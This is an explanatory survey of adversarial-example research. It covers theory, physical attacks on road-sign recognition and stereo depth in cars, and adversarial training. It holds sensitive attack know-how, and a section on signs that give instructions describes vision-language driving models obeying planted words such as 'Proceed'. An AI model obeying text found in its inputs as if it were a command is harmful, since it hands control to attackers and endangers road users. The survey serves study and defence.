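Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a result about networks instead of volumes. They consider a convolutional network whose weights are still random, as they are before training, and which sorts inputs into two classes by whether its output is positive or negative. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step flips the answer with a probability of at least 95 percent. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, the length of that step is at most a constant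 times

‖x‖ / √d

where ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 length of the input and d the number of values in it. This is roughly the size of one typical value in the picture. Apart from the constant, no attack could do much better, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of this order.

The idea of the proof is simple, although the details are not. With high probability, the output is no larger than some number a, and the gradient has a length of at least some number C. Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3. An attacker who follows the gradient for that distance changes the output by at least

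(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is more than a, so the output changes sign. The full proof extends the argument to a single step.

The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed, the number of feature maps doesn't grow much from one layer to the next, the picture is large enough, and the nonlinearity is smooth. The last assumption excludes ReLU but allows its smooth variants. Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for ReLU.

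The theorem applies to networks with random weights. These networks have learned no features, yet small changes to the input flip their answers, so learned features cannot be the only possible cause. But the theorem doesn't establish that real classifiers have the same weakness, because training changes the weights and could remove the weakness or make it worse.

### Features that share directions

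Olah and colleagues suspected that networks store more features than they have neurons, an arrangement they called superposition. If a layer stores 100 features in 20 numbers, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. A network can filter out this interference by subtracting a threshold, as long as few features are active at once.

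Suppose a stop-sign feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 60 other features, and the network ignores values below 0.3. An ordinary picture activates three of the 60 at a strength of 0.5 each. This adds 3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 to the stop-sign feature, which the network ignores. An attacker instead activates all 60 at a strength of 0.1 each, which adds 60 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.6, twice the threshold. The attacker's 60 activations still have a smaller combined ℓ2 length than the original three, about 0.77 compared with 0.87.

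Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on toy networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then rebuild them. Such networks store more features on top of one another when the features are rarely active. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying the chance that a feature is active from 100 percent down to 10 percent. Vulnerability rose with superposition, and the correlation was about 0.99 when they repeated the test with an attack from earlier work. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability among networks that stored features in pairs with opposite directions.

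They then reversed the experiment and used adversarial training to make the toy networks more robust, which also reduced superposition. In one pair of networks that they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust network. Some robust networks were harder to fool than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number. A network that stores more features also gives an attacker more to exploit, and these experiments do not fully separate that effect from the effect of overlap.

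The evidence from a real network is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained *sparse autoencoders* on the layer outputs of versions of ResNet-18, an ImageNet network, with different degrees of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs each output as a combination of a few features from a long list. With the same number of active features, the reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

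Gorton and Lewis could not test whether reducing superposition would make ResNet-18 more robust because, as they acknowledge, nobody has a method for changing superposition directly in a real network. Their results would also fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, fewer features share the same space, so superposition falls. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes the same link between interference and attacks, also using toy models.

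### How widely the confident inputs spread

Salvatore and colleagues looked at all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, including those that look like nothing to a person. For CIFAR-10 they set the threshold at a confidence of 0.9. To sample the inputs for "cat", they started from random noise, repeatedly changed the picture to raise the network's confidence in "cat", and stopped when it passed 0.9. They then measured how many directions the samples spread out in, using the *participation ratio*:

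(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where D is the number of values in a picture and each λ is the variance of the samples in one direction. If three directions have a variance of 1, the ratio is 3. If one has a variance of 1 and two have 0.01, it is only 1.04.

For CLIP, an input had to reach a similarity of 0.6 between picture and text, about twice that of natural pictures. The table compares the high-confidence inputs with natural pictures of the same kind.

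| Network | Values per picture | Confident inputs | Natural pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small pictures | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | more than 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | more than 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 pictures and at least 500 for the WideResNet's confident inputs. This measure tends to underestimate when there are many dimensions. For CLIP, a string of random letters produced as wide a spread of samples as "a photo of a bedroom", and both sets looked like noise.

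Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class fills so much of the space that any picture is close to every class. In a simplified model, they treated a class as an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and calculated its average squared distance from a random point. This fell from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still four times the length of a change of 8/255 to every value. The model therefore supports the claim that classes get closer as they gain dimensions, but its distances are too large to explain adversarial examples.

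Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy, the more robust ones had confident inputs that spread over fewer dimensions and lay farther from random noise. The distance from natural pictures to these inputs closely tracked the distance from noise. Even for the most robust networks, the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions the inputs spread over, was about 250, compared with 10 for natural pictures.

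The samples from one network with a robust accuracy of 43 percent were still all unrecognisable, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 across classes. Another network, with a robust accuracy of 71 percent, produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, whose classes had ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples are spread across directions, not dimension in the strict sense. Strictly speaking, the set of confident inputs always has 3,072 dimensions, because if a network gives a picture a confidence of 0.95, a small enough change in any of the 3,072 directions will leave it above 0.9. How evenly the samples are spread depends on how Salvatore and colleagues collected them. The samples start as noise, spread evenly in every direction, and stop moving once the network is confident. If a short move is enough, they keep most of that even spread. A high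 ratio may therefore partly reflect the short distance from noise, and the link between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The comparison with people is also indirect, because Salvatore and colleagues measured natural photographs. People also confidently recognise cats in drawings and grainy pictures, so the inputs they accept must be more varied than the photographs.

Data from the 18 networks can't establish whether a smaller spread makes a network more robust. None of the developers had tried to reduce this spread, and adversarial training could lower the spread and raise robustness without one causing the other.

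### The boundary around 100 pictures

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far real pictures lie from the decision boundary in different directions. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, ten per class, all of which their networks classified correctly. For each picture, they searched for the shortest change that reached the boundary, then for the shortest one at right angles to all the earlier changes, and repeated this until they had 50 directions. They did this for ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, each with ordinary and with adversarial training.

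The table gives the percent accuracy of one network from each kind of training when the attacker may change the input along only one of these directions.

| ℓ2 length of change | Ordinary, nearest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarial training, nearest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
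| 0.25 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 79.9 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.3 | 73.6 |

A change of length 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions fooled the ordinary network on every picture. The changes for that network were still hard to see in the fiftieth direction, while those for the network with adversarial training became noticeable at around the twentieth.

Paiton and colleagues also tested 100 random mixtures of the directions at each stage. The boundary was usually close along these mixtures too, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. Adversarial examples therefore seem to form large connected regions, which makes it less surprising that so many different attacks find them. This contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' early idea that adversarial examples are isolated points that random sampling almost never hits.

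The smooth picture partly reflects what Paiton and colleagues could measure. They left out mixtures in which the boundary lay beyond the permitted pixel values, which sometimes left as few as 40 percent for the ordinary network. They also used only fifty directions out of 3,072. But the search may have missed shorter changes, so the true distances could be even smaller than those they found.

For 50 of the pictures, they also measured the boundary's curvature at the points where the first ten directions cross it. Near the pictures, the ordinary network's boundary curved both toward and away from the picture, on average slightly away. After adversarial training, the boundary was flatter and farther away. The type of training affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did.

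The flatter boundary does not fit easily with the linear account. If too much linearity made networks fragile, we would expect robust networks to have more curved boundaries. But Goodfellow and colleagues were describing how the scores change between a picture and the boundary, and the boundary's flatness does not determine that.

### Human vision

People still recognise a photograph after every pixel value has changed by up to 8/255, and most don't notice the change. Since human vision withstands changes of this size, it must be possible for a classifier of photographs to do so.

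Human vision may have adversarial examples too. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a brain as an attacker can for a network, so experiments on people have to rely on transfer, testing whether changes that fool networks cause people to make the same mistakes. Such tests may underestimate how easily people can be fooled, as they would for a network.

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool several networks at once and showed them to people for a fraction of a second. People chose the class the attacker intended more often than they did with control pictures, so people glancing quickly seem to rely on some of the same features as networks do. Because they had so little time to look, the result is weak evidence that people who can look for longer are vulnerable to the same changes.

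*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a different kind of test, in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give each one. They did well above chance on most of the images. The result doesn't mean that the images fooled them, because they were predicting the computer's answer from a choice of labels. It does suggest that people can sometimes see what the network responds to if they look for it, and that the line between robust and non-robust features is less sharp than the theory assumes.

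### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Training can tilt the boundary to make use of predictive but fragile features, and an attacker who changes thousands of pixels can exploit that tilt because the small effects add up. A shortage of examples makes it harder to learn weights accurate enough to withstand such an attack. Superposition may be how a network fits so many fragile features into a limited number of neurons.

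The disagreement is about what would happen if one of these causes were absent. Ilyas and colleagues would expect an ordinary network to be much more robust if no fragile feature predicted the label. Gorton and Lewis would expect it to stay fragile as long as its features shared directions. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem raises the possibility that a network would be fragile even without learned features.

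Researchers could test these predictions with artificial pictures, because they would control which patterns predict the label. One training set would contain visible shapes and a faint predictive pattern, and another would contain only the shapes. The researchers would train narrow and wide networks on each set and attack all of them. If removing the faint pattern made networks of both widths robust, fragile features would be the main cause. If extra width helped with or without the pattern, superposition would be more likely, provided that the wide networks used the extra neurons to separate their features rather than store more. If all the networks remained fragile, the cause would have to be something more general about networks or high-dimensional spaces.

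To test the hypothesis of Salvatore and colleagues, researchers would need to train a network to give low confidence to noise and other meaningless inputs, without training it on adversarial examples. If the network's confident inputs then spread over far fewer dimensions but its robust accuracy did not improve, a wide spread would be a symptom of fragility, not its cause.

Settling the dispute between Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran requires estimating how many adversarial examples exploit flaws peculiar to one network. An experimenter could run an ordinary attack, separate the adversarial examples that transfer to other networks from those that do not, and repeat the relabelling experiment on each group. If a new network learned to classify clean pictures only when trained on the examples that transfer, the number that do not transfer would be a rough estimate.

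## Attacks on physical objects and complete systems

An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign controls only the sticker, rather than every number the classifier receives, as they would by editing a picture file. Changing light, the lens, the image sensor and the software that finds the sign in the picture can each weaken or erase the alteration before it reaches the classifier.

### Printing and photographing

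Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the main obstacles to attacking a road sign. As a car approaches, the sign's size and angle in the picture change continuously, and the light may change. The attacker can't alter the background, as most attacks on image files do. Printers reproduce some colours badly, and a camera may not register a faint change. The stop signs in their tests were 76 cm high. When such a sign is 15 pixels high in the picture, a 10 cm sticker covers about two pixels by two, and any finer pattern on it is lost.

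In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether ordinary adversarial examples still work after printing. They altered ImageNet pictures to fool Inception V3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages by hand with a phone. Each test used 102 randomly chosen pictures. The table shows the results in percent for changes of up to 16 grey levels. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that printing and photographing undid.

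| Attack | Accuracy, photos of clean pictures | Accuracy, altered files | Accuracy, photos of altered pictures | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 79.8 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
| Many small steps, any wrong class | 72.9 | 28.4 | 49.0 | 40.4 |
| Many small steps, least likely class | 71.1 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 72.2 |

The attack that was most effective on image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtler patterns that many-step attacks produce, which a camera destroys more easily. In separate tests on files, changing the brightness or contrast undid few attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80 to 90 percent of the many-step ones.

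These conditions were easy for the attacker. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the camera was directly in front of the page and that the distance and lighting hardly varied.

### Optimising over many views

An attacker can prepare for this variation by including it in the search. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did this for a printed patch that makes a classifier answer "toaster". In each round, a program pastes the patch into random pictures at random places, sizes and angles. It then computes the gradient with respect to the patch and adjusts the patch to raise

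the average of log P(toaster | A(p, x, l, t))

where A(p, x, l, t) is the picture x with the patch p pasted at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a confidence of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives 0.5 from both. Their average confidence is the same, but the average logarithms are −2.31 and −0.69, so the search prefers the patch that works moderately well from both angles.

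Brown and colleagues put no limit on how much the patch could change the pixels it covered. They trained one patch against five ImageNet networks at once, printed it and laid it on a table next to a banana. The patch changed one network's classification of the scene from "banana" with 97 percent confidence to "toaster" with 99 percent. They also tested each patch size by digitally pasting patches into 400 test pictures. A large enough patch trained on four of the networks also worked on the fifth, and was far more effective than a photograph of a real toaster. The patch was less effective on another developer's phone app, where it had to fill a significant part of the picture.

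Patches largely replaced faint noise in this research because they suit physical attacks better. Cameras register them easily, and they work in scenes the attacker has never seen, so one person can design a patch and others can print it. People can see a patch, but many systems run without anyone checking the images. Brown and colleagues suggest that a person who noticed one might take it for art.

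Faint changes can still work if the attacker accounts for the printer and camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a search that calculates the loss from the classifier's answer to a photograph of the printed image instead of its answer to the image file. With changes of 2 to 16 grey levels, accuracy fell to zero in many of the tests. The evidence is narrow, though, because the experiment used only six pictures and one model of phone.

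### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues applied the same idea to road signs. They looked for a change δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + colour penalty + average loss over many views

where the loss is low when the classifier gives the attacker's target class. M is a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, λ sets how much the size of the change counts, and the colour penalty discourages colours that the printer can't reproduce. The views included real photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light, because simulated views can miss physical effects. To decide where the stickers should go, they first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that concentrates the change in a few places.

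They attacked two small classifiers, one trained on 17 classes of American signs and the other on the German benchmark, with American stop signs replacing the German ones. The stationary test used 15 camera positions, from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by test, a phone on a car filmed the sign as the car approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and the team classified every tenth frame. The table shows the percentage of images that the classifier labeled as the speed limit the attackers had chosen.

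| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | American | 100 | 100 |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7 | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100 | 84.8 |
| Black and white stickers | German benchmark | 80 | 87.5 |

The attackers did not test a self-driving system, though headlines presented the attack as a way to confuse self-driving cars. They had the classifiers' weights, and they cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it as it had in training. With less careful, partly random crops, the success rate of the black and white stickers fell to 70 percent on the American classifier and 60 percent on the German one.

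### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Because nobody crops pictures by hand in a moving car, the car uses a *detector*, a network that finds objects anywhere in the picture and assigns each a class. A *hiding attack* makes the detector miss a real sign, and an *appearing attack* makes it detect a sign that isn't there.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They don't reveal which four, but list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave five functions to attack.

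Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had already worked on detectors they were not made on. These were a later version of Eykholt and colleagues' method (RP2) and two newer attacks, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt attacks matched or beat the published success rates, except RP2, which was three points lower. Because the cars' own software is secret, the team made each attack on two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions give 30 combinations.

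The team ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, starting from beyond the distance at which the car normally detected the sign. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or after passing a speed limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs on every run.

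| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper (%) | Combinations that hid the sign from a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9 | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1 | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6 (average) | 2 of 30 |

The other 28 combinations had no effect on any run, so the overall success rate was 6.67 percent. Both successful attacks targeted the stop-sign function of one car, which the paper calls C2, and each hid the sign on all three runs. A function can therefore fail every time under a particular attack even when the average success rate is low. The original results also didn't predict which attack would work on a car. FTE had the highest published success rate and a reported success on an unnamed commercial car, but it hid nothing in these tests.

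Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Cars that store a detected sign

The team then investigated why so many attacks had failed. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still displayed the sign correctly, even when it had been hidden for 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds. These cars apparently store a sign's type and position until they have passed it, which Wang and colleagues call *spatial memorisation*.

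A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. If the attack succeeds with probability f at each of m independent moments, then

success in hiding a sign = fᵐ

success in making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

Suppose there are 20 such moments. An attack with a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign at each moment hides it for the whole approach with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. An attack with only a 10 percent chance of making a false sign appear at each moment succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

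Real moments are correlated because the print, the car and the weather stay the same throughout an approach, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If the moments were perfectly correlated, the two attacks would succeed 90 and 10 percent of the time, as they would with a single moment. The true rates are probably between those for independent and perfectly correlated moments. The successes against C2 suggest substantial correlation, or an attack that almost never failed on that car. With 20 independent moments per run, even an attack that worked 95 percent of the time at each moment would have less than a 5 percent chance of hiding the sign on three runs in a row.

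A car's speed also affects how many chances it has to store a sign. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If storing a sign takes one second, the cars had about 20 chances in the slow rooftop tests and would have about four at normal speed. With four independent chances, the hiding attack in the example would succeed 66 percent of the time and the appearing attack 34 percent. The rooftop tests may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic.

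### Success in a frame and success in an approach

Researchers had usually reported the share of video frames in which an attack worked, averaged over distance. Wang and colleagues measured this share for the three hiding attacks, using the detectors from each attack's original paper and full access to the weights. They then applied the formula above, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second. The table shows the results in percent.

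| Hiding attack | Average over all distances | Weakest 5-metre stretch | Whole approach, with storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

RP2 almost always hid the sign from more than 20 metres away but usually failed between 5 and 10 metres, and one weak stretch is enough for the detector to find the sign. (The last column can exceed the weakest stretch because a fast car may cross more than one stretch while it stores a sign.)

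The same method makes appearing attacks look much more dangerous. When Wang and colleagues counted frames, SIB's hiding attack did better than its appearing attack, but over a whole approach the appearing attack succeeded 87.6 percent of the time and the hiding attack 45.1 percent. Against detectors that weren't used to make the attacks, the rates were 64.2 and 12.4 percent. These rates assume that an attack's success at one moment is independent of its success at others, and Wang and colleagues didn't try appearing attacks on the four cars.

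The 51.6 and 6.67 percent figures therefore differ in both target and measure. The three hiding attacks worked in 39.1 percent of frames on average when tested on six public detectors they were not made on. Applying the formula lowers this to 12.6 percent of approaches, even though no commercial car is involved.

Storage does not fully explain why the attacks failed on the cars. C1 did not keep a stop sign after it disappeared, yet all six attacks on its stop-sign function failed. C2, the only car that any attack fooled, did store signs. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the software to find out why, but they could rule out stored maps, because no map would include a sign that somebody had just put up on a roof.

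They also didn't test attacks like those of Eykholt and colleagues, which make a classifier misclassify one sign as another. Whether such an attack succeeds would depend on whether the car replaces its stored detection with a later one. If it doesn't, the attack has to work from far away, where the car first detects the sign. If it does, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work just before the car passes it.

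### Striped patterns and distance

Much recent work attacks a different part of the car, the estimate of how far away things are. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software matches each point in the left picture with the same point in the right one and measures how far it has shifted. The distance is

distance = focal length × separation of the cameras / shift

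If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 0.3 metres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between their images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match almost as well, and these correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used this ambiguity to control the estimated distance of real obstacles with simple repeating patterns, without searching for an adversarial pattern. They tested the attack on two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with laser measurements, and two commercial cameras. With one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving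 framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle at a controlled test site. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker. This makes it an ordinary safety problem as well as a security problem.

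Repetition alone doesn't always work. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with a simple repeated pattern had almost no effect: the estimated distance was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. It addressed this by optimising the intervals between the repetitions. The difference from the results of Bhupathiraju and colleagues may come from the depth software tested or from the choice of pattern, since theirs exploits the way stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also found repeated blocks effective when combined with dense gaps and sharp edges. It tested printed patches with cameras on a ground vehicle, which collected about 144 pairs of pictures per test. The vehicle had no separate sensor to measure the true distance, so the researchers inferred it from the pictures.

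Other attackers might cover a whole object or tamper with the camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that covers an entire vehicle or person and is optimised to be consistent in both cameras' views. Without that consistency, it had little effect. The attack transferred less well to some depth networks than to others. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera produced a false surface about 2 metres away when the real one was at 21 metres. The clean second lens did not prevent the error. This attack requires the attacker to get close enough to touch the car.

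### Signs that give instructions

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which can read text on a sign and treat it as an instruction. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University exploited this using signs with words such as "Proceed". According to MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come*, the attack succeeded 81.8 percent of the time in the driving tests. The researchers used GPT-4o and the open model InternVL, and the results differed between the two.

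In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) reports that small changes in appearance affected whether the attack worked. Black letters on neon green failed in one scene, but yellow letters on a darker green succeeded. The team used simulations and a miniature robotic car, so the success rate doesn't apply to cars on sale. The attack could still get past a safeguard that limits ordinary sign attacks. Ismail argues that a car that misses a stop sign may brake when it senses cross traffic, whereas an instruction can influence the decision to brake.

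### What to ask of a demonstration

Attacks on physical objects differ in which model they target and how much the attackers know about it. Eykholt and colleagues had the weights of the two classifiers they attacked, which received neatly cropped images of signs. Wang and colleagues had no access to the software of the cars they tested, and most of their attacks, which were of the same kind, failed.

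The significance of an attack also depends on which system the model was part of and what counted as a failure. If a model misclassifies one frame, the driver may never see the error. Wang and colleagues checked the car's display, but they didn't test whether a car would drive through a junction. The half-second projection triggered braking, but in a driving framework at a test site, not in a commercial car.

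Tests often include very few independent trials. Frames from one drive share the same light and the same print, so a hundred frames are much weaker evidence than a hundred drives. Wang and colleagues made three runs per combination, which they say is more than earlier tests on commercial cars. They argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, because the three always agreed. But at 95 percent confidence, three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63 percent, and three successes out of three are compatible with a rate as low as 37 percent. Bringing the upper limit below 10 percent would take 29 failures in a row. The team estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours for each car, and the light would have changed completely by then.

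## Training and certifying a more robust classifier

In *adversarial training*, the developer attacks the unfinished network at every training step and trains it on the altered pictures. This makes the classifier much harder to fool with changes no larger than those allowed in training, but it takes more computing and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. It also doesn't prove that no attack will succeed, which *certification* methods try to do.

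### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the weights w with the lowest average loss. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

minimise over w the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of ℓ(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

In the maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, and in the minimum, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even on the worst version of each picture. If the loss on a picture were small for every permitted change, no attack within the budget could fool the network on it. The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in the 1940s, long before deep learning.

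For a linear classifier, one fast gradient sign step finds the exact worst case, and each weight lets the attacker lower the score by ε times the weight's size. The classifier with the tilted boundary used a sign's shape (1 for stop signs) and its grain (at most 0.01). With ε set to 0.1, each unit of weight on grain adds at most 0.01 to a stop sign's score but lets the attacker subtract 0.1, while each unit on shape adds 1 and lets the attacker subtract the same 0.1. Training on the worst case therefore pushes the weight on grain towards zero, whereas ordinary training put little pressure on that weight to shrink.

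For a deep network, developers approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent, the many-step attack. They then compute the gradient for the weights as if the altered picture were fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. But ReLU and max pooling make the loss non-smooth, and the attack may miss the maximum. Even so, the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

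### The loop and its cost

Each training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Move each picture to a random starting point within the budget.
3. Run a few steps of the attack against the network's current weights.
4. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, with their original labels, and its gradient for the weights.
5. Update the weights, discard the altered pictures and take the next batch.

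The developer has to generate new adversarial examples throughout training, because existing examples may no longer fool the classifier once its weights change. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. The ten extra passes take less computation than ten ordinary training steps, probably because the attack needs gradients only for the pixels, not the weights.

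Training with a single-step attack would take much less computation, but it can fail badly. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method and a large budget, the network learned to resist only the narrow set of changes this attack produces and had no robustness to many-step attacks. With a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds much the same changes as many steps.

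*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. It uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, to compare networks at four budgets. At the budget where the networks did best, robust accuracy was 22.68 percent with one-step training and 23.78 percent with ten-step training. At the budget where they did worst, it was 0 percent with one-step training and 4.13 percent with ten-step training. A one-step method with an added correction reached 3.46 percent at that budget, which shows that much of the collapse can be avoided without the ten-step attack.

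The developer also has to choose the budget before training. The digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 held up well against changes of that size, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger.

Robust classification also needs a larger network. The smallest digit network in these experiments, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but gave the same answer for every picture when trained against the many-step attack. A robust boundary has to leave room around every training picture, so it can be much more complicated than one that only separates the pictures.

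### The first results

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using seven attack steps of 2/255 each. The table shows its accuracy on test pictures.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3 |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 56.1 |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0 |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 45.8 |
| 7 steps on a separately trained robust copy, then transfer | 64.2 |
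| 7 steps on an ordinary network of the same design, then transfer | 86.0 |

Changes computed on an ordinary network hardly affected the robust one, but an attacker with the robust network's weights could fool it on about half of the pictures. The estimate of robust accuracy fell by four points when the attack ran for 20 steps instead of seven, so the estimate depends on the strength of the attack used to test the network.

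The results for handwritten digits were better. With a much larger budget of 0.3, accuracy was 98.8 percent on unaltered digits and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. They concluded that robust networks might be within reach, although they called the CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory".

### More pictures and larger networks

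Seven years of work then raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 71 percent. Much of the improvement came from larger networks and from artificial training pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much further the same approach could go. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures and fitted a formula to the results. For generated pictures as good as real ones, it is

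loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E stays the same, so it limits what any amount of computing can achieve. Lower-quality pictures raise E and make additional pictures less useful.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more pictures. The previous record-holder had too many weights for the number of pictures it trained on. With the same amount of computing, a network with 79 million weights beat the record-holder, which had 267 million, by about one percentage point. A larger training run, on 500 million samples, reached 73.71 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68 percent on unaltered pictures.

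That run used seven generated pictures for every real one. Another network, trained only on generated pictures, still reached 71.7 percent. This fits the theory that robustness needs more examples than ordinary accuracy does.

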